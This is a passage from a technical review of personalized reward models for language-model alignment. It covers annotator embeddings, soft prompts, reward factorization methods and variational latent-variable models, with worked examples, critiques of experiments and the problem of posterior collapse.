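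The fairness tests measured how much less accurate a model was for one quarter of the raters than for the rest. For the quarter who least often sided with the majority, majority-vote training produced gaps of 14 points on MD-Agreement and 20 on toxicity. The gaps were 7 and 4 points with heads, and 7 and 5 with AART. For the quarter with the fewest labels, the MD-Agreement gap was 14 points with heads, 6 with AART and 3 with majority-vote training. Mokhberian and colleagues conclude that AART treats these raters most evenly, which holds for irony and toxicity but not for MD-Agreement.

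### When embeddings and heads are the same model

AART's way of combining vectors has a drawback for preference models. Suppose the shared output layer is linear, as AART's appears to be, with weights v. Then

v · (φ(x, y) + e_j) = v · φ(x, y) + v · e_j.

The rater's vector adds a constant to the score. In a hate speech classifier, this usefully makes one rater stricter than another on every text, although both would still rank the texts in the same order. When the model compares two responses, both get the same constant, so it cancels and the rater's identity has no effect on the prediction. Concatenating the rater's vector with the text's vector, instead of adding them, has the same effect if the output layer is linear.

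Multiplication avoids this. Let z_j be a rater's vector of k numbers and M a shared matrix with one row for each of the backbone's d features. The score is

r_j(x, y) = φ(x, y) · (M z_j).

The product M z_j is a list of d weights, so it is an ordinary annotator head, w_j. Stacking the heads of all N raters as rows gives the matrix W = Z Mᵀ, where the rows of Z are the raters' vectors. The rank of W, which is the number of linearly independent rows, can't exceed k. Any matrix of rank k or less can also be factored this way, so embeddings of length k with this kind of output are equivalent to heads whose matrix has rank at most k. If k is at least the smaller of N and d, the embeddings can reproduce any set of heads.

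For example, suppose three raters have the weights (2, 1), (−2, −1) and (4, 2) on two features, conciseness and warmth. All three are multiples of (2, 1), so one number per rater (1, −1 and 2) is enough. If a fourth rater likes concise, cold responses and has the weights (2, −1), which aren't a multiple of (2, 1), each rater's vector needs a second number.

For 1,000 raters on Llama-3-8B, vectors of length 8 and their shared matrix need 40,768 weights, while separate heads would need 4.1 million. This saving depends on keeping the vectors short. Deng et al. and Mokhberian et al. both gave each rater as many numbers as the backbone has features (768 for a base-size model), which is no fewer than a separate yes-or-no head would need.

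Recent work often describes a rater's vector interchangeably as a head or an embedding. For example, the theoretical paper *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) gives each person a linear head on a learned J-dimensional representation, and that head is also an embedding of length J.

A nonlinear combination can represent differences between raters that a linear one of the same size can't. Suppose three raters like responses of about 50, 100 and 200 words, and each rater's score for a response is −|length − t_j|, where t_j is the rater's ideal length. The single number t_j then describes each rater completely. A linear head on the length feature can only represent "longer is better" or "shorter is better", and would need additional features for each new turning point. A small shared layer that takes length and t_j as inputs can compute all three scores. However, a flexible combination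 also has more ways to fit noise in the data.

### P-RLHF: rater vectors inside a language model

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, brought rater vectors into chatbot training. Their method, P-RLHF, gives each person a soft prompt, usually ten learned vectors placed before the text prompt as if they were extra words. Every layer of the language model can use these vectors, so the model combines them with the text in a highly nonlinear way. The paper also describes a reward model that uses a single vector per person as a linear head.

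Their experiments skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves. As in CAPO, a response's score is higher the more likely training has made it; s_j is the score under rater j's soft prompt. The loss is

loss = −α log sigmoid(s_j(chosen) − s_j(rejected)) − (1 − α) log sigmoid(s_0(chosen) − s_0(rejected)).

The subscript 0 stands for a generic user, and the model uses that user's soft prompt, e_0, for anyone without a history. Each rater's soft prompt is e_j = e_0 + o_j, where o_j is a personal offset. Every comparison counts twice, once as the rater's choice and once as the generic user's. Everyone's comparisons therefore train e_0, and with it the model behaves much like a pooled model.

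On Llama-3-8B, ten vectors contain 40,960 numbers per person, ten times as many as a linear head. Li and colleagues therefore also tried a version in which everyone shares K soft prompts and each person has only K weights for mixing them.

The first test of P-RLHF used simulated preferences. It used real summaries and labeler IDs from Reddit TL;DR for the ten labelers with the most comparisons, but replaced their choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter one. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent.

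| Model | Seven who prefer long | Three who prefer short | Unseen raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 74.8 | 25.1 | 55.4 |
| Own soft prompt | 89.3 | 94.4 | 55.3 |
| Five shared soft prompts | 89.2 | 94.8 | 54.6 |
| Two shared soft prompts | 82.3 | 51.2 | 55.0 |

The last row is odd because these data contain only two tastes, so two shared soft prompts should be enough. Since five worked, the problem is probably in training, which seems to need some spare capacity to find the two tastes. For the three raters who preferred short summaries, the chatbot learned to write nothing. Li and colleagues are right that this is the correct extrapolation from the simulated choices, but a real person who picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary.

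They then trained on the human choices in PRISM. The personalized chatbots won 62–66% of comparisons against a pooled one that also received a written description of each person. GPT-4o judged the comparisons by playing the role of the person. The test covered 76 samples from 20 people, and ties counted as wins for both sides. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), PRISM participants themselves judged a model of this kind, and it did only marginally better than a pooled one.

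### New raters have no row

Like the hypernetwork, a table of rater vectors contains no information about a new person, whose row is random until the model trains on that person's labels. Deng and colleagues trained BERT-base on 70% of the raters and tested it on the rest. On the five datasets with more than 50 raters, annotator embeddings no longer helped, and the model that used them scored between half a point and three points below the text-only model.

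In the simulated test, P-RLHF's generic user avoided the loss but brought no gain, since its accuracy on unseen raters was practically the same as the pooled model's. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) sets a new person's learned vector to zero and relies on a shared network that reads the person's history. This approach beat prompting-based methods on two personalization tasks, but all of its information about a new person comes from the history rather than the table of learned vectors.

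The other option is to learn the new row from a few labels while keeping the rest of the model fixed. This is hardly feasible when the row is a soft prompt of 40,960 numbers and each person provides as few comparisons as in PRISM. It is much more promising when a person is described by a handful of weights on parts already trained on other raters' data, which is how *PerSPL* (2026) handles unseen users.

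## How can many raters' rewards be built from a few shared parts?

Reward factorization gives all raters the same few reward functions and lets each rater weight them differently. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write rater u's reward for response y to prompt x as

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V w_u.

The vector e(x, y) holds the d numbers that the backbone computes for the prompt and response. All raters share the matrix V, which has d rows and K columns. Each column turns e(x, y) into one score, so V supplies K rewards. The vector w_u contains rater u's weights on those rewards. This is the same formula as for annotator embeddings combined by multiplication, with w_u as the embedding and V w_u as the equivalent head.

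In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trace the approach to collaborative ranking, a technique from recommender systems that uses a few comparisons per user to fill in a table of users' scores for items. The technique assumes that the table is the product of two much thinner ones. An online shop can give each item its own column, but a language model can write a practically unlimited number of responses, so LoRe computes the shared rewards from the text of each response instead.

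### Two shared rewards and three raters

Suppose one shared reward measures how concise a response is and the other measures how warm it is. Response A is short and impersonal, so it scores 2 on conciseness and 0 on warmth. Response B is long and friendly, so it scores 0 on conciseness and 1 on warmth. A is ahead by 2 on conciseness and behind by 1 on warmth.

| Rater | Weight on concise | Weight on warm | Score gap, A minus B | Chance of choosing A |
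|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 | 40% |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 − 0.8 = −1.6 | 17% |

Raters 2 and 3 care equally about warmth, but rater 3 dislikes short responses, so rater 3's weight on brevity is negative. To predict all three raters' choices on a new pair, the model only has to compute the two shared scores for each response.

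### Four versions

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* uses this architecture and calls it the reward-feature model. LoRe also uses it, as does PReF, which Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) present in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) describe a related, slightly older method in *PAL*.

| Method | Allowed weights | Trained together on seen raters | Fitted for a new rater |
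|---|---|---|---|
| Reward features | Any sign | Whole network and weights | Weights |
| LoRe | Non-negative, summing to one | Linear layer on a frozen backbone, and weights | Weights |
| PReF | Any sign, with a penalty on large ones | Reward network and weights | Weights, from questions the method selects |
| PAL | Non-negative, summing to one | Small network on a frozen backbone, prototype raters, and weights | Weights |

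Learning the shared rewards and the raters' weights together is hard because the loss depends on their products. It can therefore have many local minima, and different starting points can lead to different models. When a new rater is added, the shared rewards stay fixed. In the first three methods, fitting the new rater's weights is then a logistic regression with K inputs, so any local minimum is also a global one.

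The reward-feature experiments tested whether the shared part needs to be trained on data that identifies the rater behind each choice. Each simulated rater liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. With ten comparisons from each of 500 unseen raters, a model with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of their other choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to the same ten comparisons brought no improvement over the pooled model. The paper's explanation is that a backbone trained without rater identities does not capture what raters disagree about. That would be a problem for LoRe, which uses a frozen backbone from a pooled reward model. But refitting the layer also meant learning about 2,000 weights from ten comparisons, compared with 32 for the reward-feature model, and this alone could explain the failure.

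LoRe is the simplest of the four to train. It averages the loss over each rater's comparisons before averaging over raters, so a rater with ten labels counts as much as one with a thousand. Its published accuracies are unreliable because of an error in the released preprocessing code.

PReF has a more involved training procedure. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the labels in a table with one row per rater and one column per pair of responses. A singular value decomposition of this table gives starting values for the weights and shared rewards, and training then refines both. Without these starting values, results varied much more between runs. The table is only useful if many raters judged the same pairs, which PRISM's participants did not. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate the raters and supply 50 labels per prompt, so their PRISM results describe simulated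 raters. With 40 labels from each new rater, using more than six shared rewards improved results only slightly.

PReF also chooses what to ask a new rater. Let φ be the difference between two responses' shared rewards. After some questions, PReF computes

H = Σ_s p_s(1 − p_s) φ_s φ_sᵀ + βI,

where p_s is the predicted probability for question s, β is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and I is the identity matrix. It then looks for the pair with the largest √(φᵀH⁻¹φ), where the prediction is most uncertain. Suppose a rater has answered four questions in which the responses differed by one point in conciseness and not at all in warmth, each with a predicted probability of 50%. With β = 0.1, the entries of H are 1.1 for conciseness and 0.1 for warmth. The uncertainty about a one-point difference is then 0.95 for conciseness and 3.16 for warmth, so the next question should vary warmth.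 In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were worth more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried the method on 28 volunteers, using shared rewards learned from simulated raters. After 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred the personalized response to GPT-4o's default one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. They did not test responses optimized for a pooled reward as a control, so some of that preference may be for qualities everyone likes.

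Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, object that these methods estimate each rater's weights separately and as single values, even when the rater gave few labels. PReF computes uncertainty but uses it only to choose which questions to ask. Lee and colleagues instead train a network that takes a rater's choices and outputs a distribution. They compute the weights from that distribution without fitting them separately for each rater.

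### PAL and ideal points

PAL builds on a model of choice by the psychologist Clyde Coombs, in which a person has an ideal point in the same space as the options and prefers whichever option is closer. In PAL's first version, the score is

r_u(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖²,

where f is a small shared network and a_u is the rater's ideal point. The ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes, so every rater lies somewhere between them.

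Distance looks like a different principle from weighted sums, but expanding the square gives

r_u(x, y) = −‖f(x, y)‖² + 2 f(a_u) · f(x, y) − ‖f(a_u)‖².

The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in a comparison. The middle term is a factorized reward with f(a_u) as the weights. The first term is one more shared reward, with the same weight for every rater.

The extra term lets the model represent a rater who prefers a moderate amount of a feature. Suppose the only feature is length, measured in hundreds of words, and a rater with ideal length t compares a 50-word response with a 200-word one. The short response's reward minus the long one's is (4 − 0.25) − 2t(2 − 0.5) = 3.75 − 3t. A rater whose ideal is 100 words (t = 1) prefers the short response by 0.75, and one whose ideal is 200 words (t = 2) prefers the long response by 2.25. Two shared rewards, length and squared length,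 are enough to represent every possible ideal length.

PAL's second version lets the ideal point change with the prompt and replaces distance with a dot product. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of the factorized reward. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a reimplementation that also uses a dot product, but its ideal point is a fixed average of prototypes. Some results published under the name PAL are therefore not tests of the ideal-point model.

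Chen and colleagues tested the prompt-dependent version on simulated raters who each had one of two to six interests, such as art or math. Accuracy approached 100% once the model had as many prototypes as interests. With extra prototypes, new raters had to answer more questions. They tested the distance version on the human choices in Reddit TL;DR, where ten prototypes did no better than one.

### Why the sign of the weights matters

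LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. With a single shared reward v, the only possible weight is 1, so every rater has the same reward, e(x, y) · v, and the model is pooled. Signed weights allow any multiple of v, so a rater with weight −1 ranks responses in the opposite order from a rater with weight 1.

LoRe can match signed weights by adding the opposite reward. With the two columns v and −v and weights w and 1 − w, a rater's reward direction is (2w − 1)v, which covers every multiple of v from −1 to 1, and training can lengthen v if that range is too narrow. In general, K weights that sum to one have only K − 1 degrees of freedom, so LoRe needs K + 1 shared rewards to represent what signed weights can represent with K.

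Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 simulated raters built from ten concepts, some of them stylistic. All the raters judged responses from the same pool. If each rater had judged responses tailored to them, a single shared reward could have succeeded just by detecting which response was tailored.

| Shared rewards | LoRe | Signed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9% | 89.0% |
| 2 | 88.8% | – |

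LoRe with two shared rewards performed as well as signed weights with one, as the algebra predicts. Because one shared reward with signed weights reached 89%, these raters must differ mostly along one dimension, so the test is less demanding than one would expect from its ten concepts.

### Separating common taste from personal taste

Even with signed weights, w_u mixes what rater u shares with everyone else and what is particular to u. Eldagla and colleagues' method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), splits it:

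w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

The population term w̄ is the same for all raters, and δ_u is rater u's deviation. For the three raters above, the average weights are w̄ = (0.2, 0.6), and the deviations are (0.6, −0.4), (0, 0.2) and (−0.6, 0.2). With all deviations set to zero, the model predicts the same 45% chance of choosing response A for every rater. The difference in accuracy between this model and the full one measures what the deviations contribute. On the human choices in PRISM and Community Alignment, this difference was close to zero.

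The choices alone don't determine the split, since adding a constant vector to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ_u changes no prediction. The training loss settles it with two penalties:

λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ (1/N) Σ_u ‖V δ_u‖²,

where N is the number of raters. At the minimum, the average deviation equals λ_pop/λ_δ times the population term. In Eldagla and colleagues' main analysis, these strengths were 0.01 and 10, so the deviations average to a thousandth of w̄ and practically everything the raters have in common goes into the population term.

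For a new rater, RBD keeps V and w̄ fixed and fits only δ_u. A rater with no labels gets the population's reward, much like the generic user in P-RLHF.

### Why a single shared reward has no fixed meaning

It is tempting to inspect the columns of V one by one and give each a name. For signed weights, a short proof shows why this fails. Let R be any invertible K-by-K matrix, and replace V with VR and every w_u with R⁻¹w_u. Then

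(VR)(R⁻¹w_u) = V(RR⁻¹)w_u = V w_u.

Every rater's reward direction stays the same, so the scores, predictions and loss do too. RBD's penalties also stay the same because they depend only on V w̄ and V δ_u.

In the example, we can replace the two shared rewards, conciseness and warmth, with their sum and difference. The raters' weights become (0.5, 0.3), (0.5, −0.3) and (0.2, −0.6). Response A is now ahead by 1 on the sum and by 3 on the difference, so the score gaps are still 1.4, −0.4 and −1.6. Because the gaps are the same, we could not tell from any data whether the raters care about conciseness and warmth or about their sum and difference.

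PReF's penalty on the length of the weight vectors does not fix the basis, because rotating all the vectors leaves their lengths the same. LoRe's constraint rules out many changes of basis, but not all. For example, raters 1 and 2 could have the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two other shared rewards, "mostly concise" and "mostly warm", without changing any predictions about them.

The reward directions V w_u, the population direction V w̄ and the space spanned by the columns of V do not depend on the choice of basis. To get interpretable axes, Eldagla and colleagues recommend computing the main directions in which the vectors V δ_u vary, since these do not depend on the basis either.

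### How many raters, and how different?

Sharing saves labels only on the shared part. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, showed this for an ideal-point model in which all raters share one measure of distance. Each item has a known vector x of d features, rater k has an ideal point u_k, and the squared distance between them is (x − u_k)ᵀM(x − u_k). The shared matrix M contains D = d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers. For two items x_i and x_j, the difference in squared distance is

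x_iᵀMx_i − x_jᵀMx_j − 2u_kᵀM(x_i − x_j).

The last term multiplies two unknowns, but substituting v_k = −2Mu_k makes the expression linear in M and v_k. With N raters there are D + dN unknowns, so the raters must supply at least that many comparisons, or d + D/N each on average. With ten features, a single rater would need 65 comparisons, while 100 raters would need about 10.6 each. Learning the shared measure of distance then takes less than one comparison per rater on average, but every rater still has to supply at least ten to locate their own ideal point.

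These counts are optimistic because Canal and colleagues assume that each comparison gives the exact difference between the two items' distances from the rater's ideal point. A real choice gives only the sign of that difference, and sometimes the wrong sign. Even with enough comparisons, nothing can be learned if every item is equally far from each rater's ideal point, because all the differences are then zero.

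*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* derives a limit that depends on the number of raters. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from a population, label n comparisons each. For a given model, the gap between its loss on these data and its expected loss over the population is, with probability 1 − δ, at most about

√(2 ln(2/δ) × (W/n + B) / m).

W is the average variance of the loss within one rater's comparisons, and B is the variance between raters' average losses. (The exact bound also has a term that shrinks as 1/m.) Collecting more labels per rater reduces only W/n, so with a fixed set of raters the bound never reaches zero. If W and B are equal, one comparison from each of 1,000 raters gives a bound less than half as large as ten comparisons from each of 100 raters.

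The paper concludes that one comparison per rater is the best use of a fixed budget, but its bound covers only how well training loss reflects population loss, not how low population loss can get. A single choice cannot separate a rater's taste from chance, so one comparison per rater is a poor basis for learning how raters differ.

Having many raters also helps little if they all have the same tastes. If none of them cares about warmth, an error in the warmth reward doesn't change any predictions, so their choices cannot correct it. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* formalizes this in a theorem. The theorem assumes a finite set of raters whose true rewards are weighted sums of J shared rewards, and whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula or its extension to more than two responses. The possible models must have continuous scores and form a closed and bounded set that includes the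 true model. Each rater's favorite response to a prompt must also beat all others by at least a fixed margin.

Let λ_i be rater i's true weights and g the error in the shared rewards for some response. The average squared effect on raters' scores is

E[(λ_i · g)²] = E[gᵀGg], where G = E[λ_i λ_iᵀ].

The diversity condition requires this average to stay above some fixed positive number for all wrong models that have nearly the right weights but would still recommend an inferior response to someone. The condition holds if G has full rank, meaning that the raters' weights span all J dimensions, which takes at least J raters. For the three raters in the example, G has 0.28 and 0.44 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so an error in either shared reward would show up in someone's choices. If all three ignored warmth, the 0.44 would be zero.

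The theorem is about a system that collects comparisons, refits its model and favors the responses that currently score highest. Its regret is the reward lost whenever its top-ranked response is not the rater's favorite. If the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Otherwise, worst-case regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds for any learner in a broad class.

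The proof of the first part starts from the fact that a model's expected regret per round is either zero or above some minimum. Diversity ensures that every model with regret also fits the raters' choices worse by a fixed amount. The system stays close enough to its original mix of responses that new comparisons keep providing evidence of the worse fit. The probability of selecting such a model therefore falls exponentially, and the total expected regret is finite. For the second part, the proof constructs two possible ground truths that are almost impossible to tell apart but require different recommendations.

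However, the theorem's other assumptions already appear to imply the condition. Suppose the weights of a sequence of wrong models approach the true ones, and the effect of the models' errors on raters' scores vanishes. Because the set of models is closed and bounded and the scores are continuous, the models' scores approach the true scores. Once they are within half the margin of the true scores, each rater's favorite ranks first and there is no regret. The paper's result for a fixed dataset also suggests this, since it shows without the diversity condition that the number of comparisons needed to reduce expected regret to ε grows only as log(1/ε).

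Diversity matters more clearly for unseen raters, but the theorem doesn't cover them because it assumes a fixed set of raters. A system trained on people who ignore warmth may serve them perfectly and still have no usable warmth reward for a new rater who values it. The paper's experiments don't cover this case either. Its online simulation had ten raters, ten shared rewards and 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 comparisons per rater, compared with a median of 19 in PRISM. The last mistake came at round 102,781 in one run and at round 379,720 in another.

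## How do latent-variable models infer a rater's tastes, and why do they sometimes ignore the rater?

In most factorized reward models, each new rater needs a separate fit, which gives one set of weights and no measure of their uncertainty. A latent-variable model replaces this fit with a second network, the encoder, which takes a few of the rater's comparisons and outputs an estimate of the rater's taste and its uncertainty. The encoder is trained on many raters, so it can handle a new rater without further training. However, training can also produce an encoder that gives the same output for everyone.

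### Variational preference learning

The best-known model of this kind is variational preference learning (VPL), from Poddar and colleagues. It scores a response in four steps.

1. A language model turns each prompt and response in the rater's past comparisons into a vector. A small network then merges the chosen and rejected vectors of each comparison into one.
2. An attention layer combines the results and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each coordinate of the latent variable z. VPL used 512 coordinates with GPT-2 and 1,024 with Llama-2-7B.
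3. The model draws a sample, z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1).
4. The reward model takes z and the vector of a new response, and returns the score r(x, y, z).

The gap between two responses' scores gives a choice probability through the Bradley–Terry formula, as before. Training maximizes

E[log P(chosen preferred to rejected | x, z)] − β KL(q(z | D_u) ‖ N(0, I)).

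D_u is the set of rater u's comparisons, and q(z | D_u) is the encoder's distribution over z for that rater. The prior, N(0, I), is a standard Gaussian that describes a rater with no observed comparisons. The first term is higher when z helps predict the rater's choices. The second term is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior, and β sets its strength.

For one coordinate, the KL divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ² = 1. If an encoder places a rater at μ = 1 with a variance of 0.25, the divergence is 0.82, so this placement improves the objective only if the first term improves by more than 0.82β.

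The variance can also help choose what to ask a new rater. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues asked the questions whose answers would reveal the most about z, and they needed half as many questions as with random selection to reach the same performance.

VPL's language experiments also used simulated raters. On the four-user version of UltraFeedback-P, VPL with GPT-2 scored 61.5% and the pooled model 53.5%. On the two-user version, VPL scored 74.8% and the pooled model was at chance. The encoder received up to eight answers drawn from a fixed survey of 100 questions. The users in the two-user version never agree, so one answer to a familiar question can tell them apart. That version therefore tests whether VPL can sort raters into two known types more than whether it can infer a rater's tastes.

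Poddar and colleagues also set β to zero in the UltraFeedback-P experiments. This removes the penalty, so nothing in the objective stops the encoder from shrinking its variances toward zero. The results suggest that the inferred vector is useful, but they don't show that its variances reflect uncertainty about the rater.

### How a model comes to ignore the rater

In posterior collapse, the encoder outputs the prior for every rater. The sample z is then pure noise, so the reward model does best by ignoring it and gives everyone the same scores. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this failure in VPL and suggested two causes. First, the encoder has to compress long texts and noisy choices into one vector, so its output is unstable early in training. Second, the reward model can learn the raters' common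 taste from the full prompt and response, without using z.

The two causes reinforce each other. Once the reward model gives z little weight, changes to the encoder barely affect the predictions, so the first term provides almost no gradient. The encoder is then trained mainly by the penalty, which moves its output toward the prior and makes z even less useful to the reward model.

With a large β, collapse can be the best solution. In the earlier example of ten raters, knowing whether a rater belongs to the group of seven or the group of three lowers the loss by about 0.3 per comparison. A latent variable that reliably separates the two groups has an average divergence of at least 0.61, the entropy of a 70–30 split. At β = 1, the penalty for that divergence exceeds the gain from one comparison. Kim and Kim used values of β no higher than 0.0001, at which the penalty for the same divergence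 is about 0.00006. That is far too small to make collapse the best solution, so when VPL collapsed in their experiments, training had failed to find a better one.

### Tests for collapse

Kim and Kim tested for collapse in three ways. The simplest is to count active units, the coordinates of z whose mean has a variance across raters above a small threshold (0.005 in their tests). If none are active, the encoder's mean is practically the same for every rater.

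Another test replaces the rater's z with a random sample from the prior and measures how much the predicted probability of the rater's actual choices falls. If the probability doesn't fall, the reward model isn't using the encoder's information.

The swap test switches the chosen and rejected responses in every comparison and runs the encoder again. The reversed data describe an imaginary rater with the opposite taste. On a simple dataset about pets, a working encoder built on Llama-3.2-3B flipped the sign of its means and left its variances almost unchanged. A collapsed encoder built on Llama-3.1-8B gave the same output as before the swap.

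Active units alone can be misleading. In one setting on two-type UltraFeedback-P, 91% of VPL's units were active, yet it scored 62.7%, compared with 62.6% for the pooled model. The encoder's output varied between raters, but this variation didn't improve predictions. The output might have reflected the topics of the questions rather than the rater's choices. The swap test could detect that, because reversing the choices leaves the topics unchanged.

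*VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, uses a stricter version of the random-noise test. It shuffles the latent vectors between users and compares the results with those from each user's own vector. A shuffled vector is realistic but belongs to another user, so any advantage of a user's own vector must come from information specific to that user.

### Swap-guided preference learning

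Kim and Kim turned the swap test into a training method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL). It adds a loss for each rater:

½[1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)] + η × ½[1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)].

Here ℓ is the vector of log-variances, and the subscript marks the encoder's output for the reversed choices. The value of cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite vectors. The first part is 1 if swapping the choices leaves the means unchanged and 0 if it reverses them. The second part, weighted by η, keeps the variances the same.

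SPL also changes how the model computes z. The encoder outputs an extra vector, c for the original choices and c_swap for the reversed ones, which SPL splits into

c_d = ½(c − c_swap) and c_s = ½(c + c_swap).

If a coordinate is 3 for the original choices and 1 for the reversed ones, c_d is 1 and c_s is 2. Reversing the choices changes the sign of c_d but doesn't change c_s, so c_d captures the direction of a preference and c_s captures background such as the topic. Two further steps each shift and stretch the Gaussian sample, with c_d affecting the shift and c_s the stretch. The final distribution can have several peaks, unlike a single Gaussian. The last change is in the reward model, which uses z to rescale and shift the response's vector.

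All the tests used simulated raters. In the pets data, both types of rater like birds most and rabbits least but disagree about cats and dogs. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent.

| Backbone | Model | Pets, two types | UltraFeedback-P, two types | UltraFeedback-P, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pooled | 57.5 | 62.3 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | VPL | 99.7 | 62.4 | 57.0 |
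| Llama-3.2-3B | SPL | 100.0 | 63.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pooled | 60.7 | 62.6 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | VPL | 75.3 | 62.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SPL | 100.0 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

With four types, VPL had no active units on either backbone at any of the three values of β that Kim and Kim tried, and it did no better than the pooled model. SPL kept at least 77% of its units active and gained four to five points, but with two types SPL gained only about one point. Reducing β did not reliably prevent collapse. On the two-type data, about 90% of VPL's units were active at β = 0.000003, but none were active at a tenth of that value.

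These accuracies are not comparable with those of Poddar and colleagues. A pooled model could not have reached 62% if the two types disagreed on every pair, so Kim and Kim's version of the data evidently includes pairs on which the types agree.

On the larger backbone, most of the improvement came from the new way of computing z. With that change and the rescaling in the reward model, but without the swap loss, accuracy on four types was 62.1%, compared with 62.2% for the full method. Adding only the swap loss to VPL left it collapsed at 57.2%. The swap loss mattered more on the smaller backbone, where removing it from the full method lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%.

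SPL still needs enough comparisons from each rater. When Kim and Kim gave the smaller model two to four comparisons per rater instead of up to eight, SPL's lead over the pooled model fell from 4.5 points to 1.2. The mirrored design may also fit human raters less well. Reversing all of a person's choices reverses even the tastes they share with everyone else, so the imaginary opposite would prefer wrong facts and broken answers. Part of the latent variable could then encode a difference that never occurs among real people.

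In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the case where each user's few labels stay on a separate device. They replaced the standard Gaussian prior with a weighted mixture of other users' distributions. They also capped the encoder's variance so that it could not match the prior just by adding noise. For one backbone, they dropped the model's own scores half the time during training, which forced the model to rely on the latent variable z.

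They simulated users by giving half of them only comparisons about helpfulness and the other half only comparisons about harmlessness. GPT-4o judged the resulting chatbots' responses against those of an untuned model. For unseen users, the new method won 63% of comparisons on helpfulness, plain VPL 49% and the pooled methods 47–48%. But it is unclear how the preference model represented taste. In its formula, z adjusts the scores of the options "A" and "B" by amounts that don't depend on what the responses contain, so a fixed z can favor a position but not a kind of response.

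### Combining a latent variable with shared rewards

Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), from Lee and colleagues, uses an inferred distribution to set a rater's weights on shared rewards. Its encoder produces a separate Gaussian for each comparison and combines them according to their precision, which is one divided by the variance:

μ_u = Σ_i (μ_i / σ_i²) / Σ_i (1 / σ_i²), and σ_u² = 1 / Σ_i (1 / σ_i²).

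Suppose three comparisons place a rater at 1, 0.4 and −0.5 on a single coordinate, with variances of 0.5, 1 and 2. The precisions are 2, 1 and 0.5, so the combined mean is (2 + 0.4 − 0.25) / 3.5 = 0.61, compared with 0.3 for a plain average. The combined variance is 1 / 3.5 = 0.29.

More comparisons always reduce the variance, even when they conflict. If two comparisons with equal variances place a rater at +1 and −1, the combined estimate has a mean of 0 and half the variance, the same as if both had placed the rater at 0. Lee and colleagues want the variance to reflect inconsistent tastes as well as scarce data, but conflict between comparisons can't affect it because the encoder sets each comparison's variance from that comparison alone.

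VRF next compares the rater's distribution with K learned Gaussians, each paired with one shared reward. The distance to the k-th is

(1/D) × (‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖σ_u − σ_k‖²),

where D is the number of coordinates. A softmax then gives closer Gaussians more weight. If there are two, centered at 1 and −1 with standard deviations of 0.5, the rater above gets weights of about 92% and 8% (with the softmax temperature set to 1). The uncertainty has no effect on these weights, because both shared Gaussians have the same spread and the second part of the distance is equal for both. It matters only if some of them are broader than others.

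The last step discounts score gaps on which the shared rewards disagree. If Δ_k is the gap between two responses on the k-th reward, VRF computes the weighted mean m = Σ w_k Δ_k and the weighted variance v = Σ w_k(Δ_k − m)². The choice probability is

sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

With weights of 92% and 8% and gaps of +2 and −2, m is 1.68 and v is 1.18, and the discount lowers the predicted probability from 84% to 80%. The discount never changes which response ranks first, so it can affect pairwise accuracy only through training. It also doesn't directly measure the model's uncertainty about the rater, because a rater who is known to care equally about two conflicting qualities gets a large discount too.

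The training loss has two more terms. One keeps the shared Gaussians apart, and the other pulls each rater's distribution toward a mixture of those Gaussians instead of toward a standard Gaussian. On PersonalLLM's simulated raters, in the setting with the most diverse tastes, VRF scored 95.3%, the pooled model 90.4% and VPL 86.6%. Removing the term that keeps the Gaussians apart lowered VRF's score to 91.7%, as did using a standard Gaussian prior. Replacing the precision-weighted combination with a plain average lowered the score by only 0.4 points, so most of the gain came from the structure of the shared space rather than from weighting comparisons by their uncertainty. On human choices, VRF's lead over the pooled model was at most a few points.

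### Reading the comparisons directly

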